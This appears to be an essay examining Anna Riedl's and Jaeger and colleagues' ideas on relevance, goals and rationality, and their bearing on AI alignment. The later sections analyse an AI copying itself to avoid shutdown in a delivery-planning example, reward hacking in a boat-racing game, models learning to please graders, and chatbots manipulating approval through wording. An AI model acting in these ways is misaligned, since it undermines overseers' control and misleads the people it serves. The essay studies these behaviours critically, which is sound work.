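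Jaeger and colleagues argue that nothing can be relevant to a system without goals of its own. A program may learn to pursue a reward, but someone else chose that reward, so they think it is only a metaphor to say that the program "wants" it.

Relevance depends on a goal, but the goal can be someone else's. A lawyer can pick out the documents that matter to a client's case without caring who wins. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the lawyer is alive and wants other things, such as a fee, but the lawyer can't use the fee to work out which documents to read. The premise is doubtful if it is about whether the lawyer can judge what matters to the case, though it is plausible if it is about whether anything matters to the lawyer.

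**Only living things have such goals.** A cell makes enzymes, which help make the materials it uses to replace those enzymes and repair its outer membrane. Each part depends on the others, and if the cycle stops, the cell dies. Jaeger and colleagues argue that keeping this cycle going is the cell's first goal. A candle flame also lasts for a while, but it does not make its own parts, and an algorithm has no comparable cycle that it must keep going to survive.

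This explains at most one goal, staying alive. People want many other things and sometimes die for them, and according to a note in the paper, nobody fully understands how survival connects to other standards of good and bad. The premise also relies on the observation that nothing outside life has this organization today, which does not show that engineers could never build it. In their 2024 interview, Riedl and Kégl discussed the related question of whether self-preservation can be imposed on a system from outside.

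**Goals, actions and opportunities shape one another.** The sixth section of the paper uses "affordances" for the opportunities and obstacles in an agent's surroundings, such as an open or shut door. The affordances an agent notices depend on its goals. It settles on one goal and one course of action, and acting changes its surroundings and sometimes its skills and goals. A lake is an obstacle to someone who can't swim, but after a few lessons they can use it as a short cut or decide to visit the island in the middle. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that nobody can list an organism's future goals, actions and affordances, whereas an algorithm needs a defined set of possibilities.

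Programs routinely simulate mutual influence, for instance between populations of foxes and rabbits, so it is no obstacle in itself. Unpredictability isn't one either, because people can write a complete program and still be unable to foresee what it will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Jaeger and colleagues make the stronger claim that life's possibilities do not form a definite set, while the possible states of a computer's memory do. They may be right about life, but the possible strings of English letters also form a definite set, and this has hardly limited what people write about.

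### Describing a process and matching its results

In an online review, Amahury López-Díaz, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, accepts much of the paper's biology but objects that its view of computation covers only conventional computers. He argues that computation can represent the circular organization of living things if it includes networks of machines that exchange information and change their own rules. He concludes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning it computes things no Turing machine can.

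This is an odd defence of computation, because it agrees with Jaeger and colleagues about ordinary computers. If judging relevance takes hypercomputation, no existing AI system can fully do it. The formal work behind the reply also does not establish that life needs hypercomputation. *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson, 2024) models a cell partly as a machine that counts how often its catalysts have acted and ends in a "death" state after a set number of rounds, and an ordinary computer could run that model.

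A more damaging objection dates from 2009, when Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed that a standard formal language for computation can simulate one of the models of life on which the 2024 paper builds. Jaeger and colleagues answer in a note that the simulation only repeats a calculation, while the parts of a cell physically build one another. They add that the issue is whether anyone can fully formalize life, not whether a computer can simulate it.

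That answer defends Jaeger and colleagues' account of cells but weakens their conclusion about AI. Simulating a cell does not produce a physical cell, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet. But a simulated pocket calculator gives the same answers as a real one. Judging which documents matter to a case is more like calculating, because the client needs only the right documents. They allow that algorithms may "mimic or emulate" the judgment of relevance, but they do not show that the imitation must give worse results.

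A model can also outperform people with an incomplete description. No model captures everything about the atmosphere, but computer forecasts of next week's weather are far better than anyone's guess from looking at the sky. The 2024 paper calls the hope for algorithms that think and act like human beings "a pipe dream". That claim therefore goes beyond the paper's argument, since it is partly a testable prediction about how well algorithms can perform.

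### Results from 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about the limits of efficient computation. One example is the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least about 88 percent of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so an efficient way to do it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

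Finding a new construction is much like thinking of the colours on the chessboard, so an algorithm can evidently find a way of looking at a problem that specialists had missed for years. But this is a success in a small world, because mathematicians had posed the question and a proof has to follow fixed rules.

Forecasting is closer to a large world, because nobody can list everything that might affect an election or a war. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) separately compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots and found a statistical tie. To forecast well, a system has to pick out the few pieces of news that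 bear on a question. Here too, people had written the questions and decided what would count as an answer, which is a large part of turning a large world into a small one.

A driverless car gets less help of this kind. Its passenger names a destination, and the car has to deal with whatever is on the road. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most drivers would see at once what a row of patrol cars across a freeway means. Waymo says nobody was hurt. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) also reports Waymo's finding that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

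These two facts are compatible because most injuries happen in ordinary traffic, where constant attention prevents many crashes, and a car can excel at paying attention yet still misread a rare scene. The freeway incidents support Riedl's view that working out what is going on is the hard part. The crash figures show that a machine can do better than people overall without matching them at this in every situation.

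Jaeger and colleagues could still say that nothing matters to any of these systems, and no test score is evidence for or against that. They could also point out that people chose the conjecture, the forecasting questions and the destinations. In a note, they allow that people and their tools may together form a larger agent, as long as living people remain the source of its agency. But it is no longer credible that algorithms cannot pick out what matters to a given goal in circumstances their programmers never listed. A harder test would be whether an AI system, left to choose its own questions, picks ones that experts come to see as worth answering. If Jaeger and colleagues called success at that imitation too, their claim would no longer be about what machines can do.

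## What this means for arguments about AI alignment

Riedl does not appear to have published an extended argument about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. At the end of her thesis, she gives the wish to "build and safeguard intelligence in machines" as one reason to study rationality. In a footnote, she also reports another researcher's argument against runaway AI progress. Her 2024 conversation with Kégl covered self-preservation and the singularity, the idea that AI could improve itself faster than people can follow. Any further implications for alignment have to be inferred from her work.

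Riedl knows the communities where many of the arguments about AI alignment developed. According to her Effective Altruism Forum profile, under the name annaleptikon, she has spent many years working full-time in community building for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often by calculation, how to do the most good. In 2024 she gave the keynote at the LessWrong Community Weekend, a gathering of people from the rationalist forum LessWrong.

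One well-known argument in these communities starts from the idea that a very capable AI would not let anyone exploit it. It would notice and correct choices that left it worse off by its own standards. An agent that avoids all such choices supposedly acts as an expected-utility maximizer. If its goal were even slightly wrong, it would gather power and resist being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. The step from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility is a coherence argument.

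### Avoiding exploitation

The forum post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* grants that people should not expect to catch a superintelligent agent being inconsistent, because the agent could notice the same mistake. But it adds that the agent might leave a mistake uncorrected if fixing it is not worth the effort.

Riedl's work on limited thinking time suggests that this exception could be large. Checking every preference against every other takes computing power, and an inconsistency does no harm until someone offers the trades that exploit it. For example, a purchasing program that prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A loses nothing if it signs one contract and never gets an offer to switch.

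A defender can answer that a powerful AI would deal with rivals who look for such openings, and who look harder the more it has to lose. Katja Grace's 2021 reply to the post, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a claim of this weaker kind, that agents that notice their inconsistencies have a reason to remove them and so tend to become more coherent, even if never perfectly so.

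In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales rejects the simple argument that an AI will maximize expected utility because it will avoid being exploited. One weak point in the argument is the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, which the forum post *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes.

Suppose an AI assistant is choosing a holiday for a family. It has no preference between a week at the beach and a week in the mountains, and it still has none when a 50-euro voucher is added to the beach holiday. No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to assign the mountains the same number as the beach both with and without the voucher, but the beach holiday is better with the voucher and so needs a higher number.

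Someone could try to exploit the assistant by offering the mountains in exchange for the beach with the voucher, and then the beach without the voucher in exchange for the mountains. This would leave the family 50 euros poorer. But the assistant can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It can then take the mountains and refuse the second trade. A defender might say that the assistant now acts as if it preferred the mountains to the plain beach holiday. That is true after this trade, but the assistant had no such preference beforehand and did not need one to protect the family's money.

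### Every behaviour fits some utility function

There is a more basic problem with calling an AI an expected-utility maximizer. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows that the description fits any agent at all, if the utility function can depend on everything that has happened and on what the agent does next. Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ an action:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

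A robot that only twitches scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less. It therefore maximizes this function perfectly, and nobody can exploit it, but it is not trying to gain power or do anything else.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are more informative when the outcomes are simpler than whole histories. Someone who swaps coffee for tea, tea for water and water for coffee has circular preferences if the outcome is the drink in the cup. If the outcome is the whole afternoon, the same person may just like variety. The axioms do not determine which description is right, so someone has to decide what counts as an outcome before anyone can test for consistency. This is a direct application of Riedl's central claim, although she has not made this argument herself. It also supports her remark in the Clearer Thinking interview that nobody can check directly whether an agent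 maximizes utility.

The post concedes that nobody would pay for a twitching robot, and argues only that intelligence by itself does not imply goals. People may still build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. According to the post, an AI with an explicitly written utility function would also usually be goal-directed, since a function someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

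Others in the online debate point out that a language model can gain many abilities by imitating human writing, without choosing actions for their consequences. Some of them doubt that imitation could take a system far beyond the best human experts, and expect that developers would need systems that plan toward results to get that far. The coherence argument therefore cannot settle whether AI systems have goals, because that depends on how developers train and use them.

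### Staying switched on

Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* makes the classic case for expecting AI systems to protect themselves. Omohundro assumes that an AI has goals, so the objection about twitching robots does not affect his reasoning.

Suppose a system has to plan a company's deliveries overnight, and there is a 30 percent chance that the operators will switch it off before it finishes. If a finished plan has a utility of 1, accepting that risk has an expected utility of 0.7. Copying itself to another computer would take some time but raise the chance of finishing to 95 percent. If nothing in its goal counts against copying, the system should copy itself.

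The system does not need to be an ideal maximizer to do this. It could have gaps in its preferences, estimate the odds badly and never calculate an expected utility. It only has to learn that its plans tend to fail when someone switches it off, and to favour plans that succeed. It does not have to be alive either. Jaeger and colleagues argue that only living things have goals of their own, but a delivery plan assigned by someone else is enough to give the system a reason to stay on.

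This is the strongest reply to anyone who finds Riedl's work reassuring, but it has limits. A system that finishes its task in a second gains almost nothing by protecting itself, and a system whose goal includes obeying its off switch has a reason not to interfere with the switch. Developers would still have to build in that goal and make sure it lasts.

Riedl's account of large worlds also gives a reason to worry about slightly wrong goals. Some mistakes in a utility function are harmless. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a function that wrongly approves of one history in which someone stubs a toe. Mistakes are serious when they involve something broad that people care about. A hospital might tell an AI system to shorten its queue and forget that the queue also gets shorter when sick people give up and go home. Whoever writes down a goal turns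 a large world into a small one, and a system that pursues only the written goal has no reason to account for what the writer left out. If Riedl is right that nobody can list everything that matters in advance, writing the goal carefully cannot fully solve this problem.

### What training rewards

Developers can also end up with a system whose goal nobody wrote down. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Riedl's thesis discusses a 2021 proposal by David Silver and colleagues that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. She writes that if they are right, reinforcement learning could fully explain rationality. For alignment, it matters whether a system trained this way learns to do the task or to please whoever grades it.

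*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. The developers assumed a high score would mean a good race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for getting ahead. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored higher than human players.

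More varied training might not prevent this. It could even encourage a model to please its grader, because that habit might help with every kind of task. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If every round is a chess puzzle, training can strengthen a chess habit 1,000 times. If the rounds are split equally among 100 subjects, training can strengthen a habit that helps in only one subject 10 times, but a habit of working out what the grader wants could still be strengthened in all 1,000 rounds.

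Ecological rationality can help explain this, though Riedl does not draw this inference herself. The environment of a model in training includes the grader, so paying attention to the grader may suit that environment very well. This becomes dangerous when the grader misses something people care about. A system can therefore be both ecologically rational and badly aligned.

### Which choice should count?

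For many chatbots, the rewards come from human preferences. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a scoring program, called a reward model, to these choices and then train the chatbot to score well. A common formula links the scores $r$ of two answers to the chance that someone picks A over B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

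Equal scores mean that half of the people pick A. A higher score for A means that more of them do.

Framing effects are a problem for reward models trained on human choices. In the outbreak experiment, 72 percent chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, but only 22 percent did when they read about deaths. A reward model trained only on the first group's choices would score the sure option 0.94 points above the gamble, while one trained only on the second group's would score it 1.27 points below. If developers combined equal numbers from both groups and ignored the wording, 47 percent would have chosen the sure option, and the model would score it 0.12 points below the gamble. It would rate the two programmes as almost equally good, although each group clearly favoured one of them.

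Including the wording in the data would let the reward model fit both groups. But a chatbot could then raise its score through its choice of wording. For example, it could lead people to approve of the sure option by describing the outcomes in terms of survivors.

Developers could instead ask each person the question in both wordings and count only the choices that stay the same. In the outbreak experiment, this method would discard at least half the participants. It would also treat every influence of wording as an error, a view Riedl rejects. In The Cognitive Science Show's *The paradigm shift in rationality with Anna Riedl*, she told Vervaeke that "you cannot optimally overcome framing effects" because the framing often matters, as in her boardroom example.

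A chatbot is often in the position of the colleague in that example, since it chooses how to describe a person's options. Its wording is useful if the chatbot is honest and knows more than the listener, but manipulative if training has taught it to say whatever wins approval. Developers can't tell which of these happened from a record of which answer people clicked on.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated. For example, a standard could require an AI medical assistant to give a patient both the survival rate and the death rate before asking them to choose. The patient might choose differently if they heard only one rate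 or only the other, but developers would not have to treat either choice as the true preference.

People would still have to judge what a standard requires in a new case, and the wording of a proposal could also sway the negotiations. But they can discuss a public rule for months, read it in several versions and change it later. This gives them a better chance of noticing a misleading frame than someone who compares two answers in a few seconds.

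### Rising costs and faster progress

The footnote in Riedl's thesis is about the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, and so on. Riedl reports a 2020 argument by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that each further gain in intelligence requires more data, computing power and research money. He wrote that "not only is there no free lunch, lunch gets more expensive every day." Riedl does not assess the argument.

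The no-free-lunch theorems themselves are a weak argument against an intelligence explosion. They compare algorithms across all possible problems, but an AI that improves AI systems only has to get better at the problems that come up in AI research.

The point that each improvement takes more work than the last is stronger, but it depends on how fast research productivity rises. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much research work as the one before, and the first takes a month. If each improvement also makes the AI systems 1.5 times as productive at research, the next takes 1.33 months and the one after that 1.78, so progress slows down. If each improvement makes them three times as productive, the next takes 0.67 months and the one after that 0.44, and in theory an infinite series of improvements would take only three months. The work doubles each time in both cases, so the increase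 in work alone does not rule out an explosion, though real progress would run into other limits, such as the time it takes to build chips and run experiments.

In the years around Schrittwieser's argument, one measure of AI progress did not show the slowdown that the argument might suggest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025, METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the time horizon of leading models, mostly on software tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour.

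Given these figures, it could still be true that each gain costs more, because companies may be spending more or finding better methods fast enough to make up for it. The figures don't show that an intelligence explosion has begun, but they make it unwise to rely on rising costs to keep progress slow. Riedl's work suggests a different reason to be cautious about the figures, which is that METR can only score a task that somebody has already turned into a small world.

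### Doing good without reliable odds

Effective altruists often decide what to do about such risks by estimating expected value. Suppose a donor can save 250 lives for certain with a million euros, or give the money to a project that might prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. Counting only lives, the project has the higher expected value if the chance that the donation prevents the catastrophe is more than about 1 in 32 million. Nobody can measure a chance that small. The project could also make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by helping a careless company build better systems.

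Several people close to Riedl's work doubt that better estimates would solve the problem. In *Jonah Wilberg on Wise Altruism*, Wigmore (2025) describes Wilberg's view that these uncertainties are hard to fit into the formal decision theory that effective altruists typically use. Wilberg draws on Vervaeke's work for an alternative. Riedl calls her own approach to ethics "autopoiethics", after autopoiesis, the process by which living things maintain themselves. Introducing a podcast conversation with her in *The Ethics of Self-Organization*, Dempsey suggests that popular effective-altruist and rationalist answers to the question of how to do good can help in some ways but may radically misframe the question.

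An effective altruist could reply that the donor has to choose anyway, and that giving a rough number at least lets others see what the choice depends on. A rough range is enough if every plausible estimate of a project's chance of success is far above 1 in 32 million and there is little risk of making things worse. Radical uncertainty is therefore a reason to distrust precise rankings of charities, but not to ignore AI risk.

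Riedl's advice amounts to staying humble about predictions, acting anyway, and learning over time which ways of acting reliably do good. She says she started by looking for whatever had the best consequences, realized how uncertain the world is and how easily she had fooled herself, and ended up with virtue ethics, which puts good character first. Her approach works well where people can recover from their mistakes, but it is less useful for a catastrophe that nobody would survive to learn from. People who worry about such a catastrophe still have to rely partly on argument and rough estimates.

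In June 2025 Riedl presented her approach to the online community Second Renaissance. One participant in *Research Call Friday 27th June* liked her local, personal approach but found it difficult compared with effective altruism, which at least simplifies ethics into formulas. Another listener, in *Reflecting on Anna Riedl's Presentation*, worried that putting the first person at the centre can drift into narcissism, and asked "Relevant to whom?" of anything that seems relevant.

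Vervaeke and Riedl explain how an agent comes to notice what matters for its own goals, but their explanation does not determine whose goals should count when goals conflict. This question applies to AI as well, because a company's AI system could become very good at picking out what matters to the company and still ignore what matters to everyone else.
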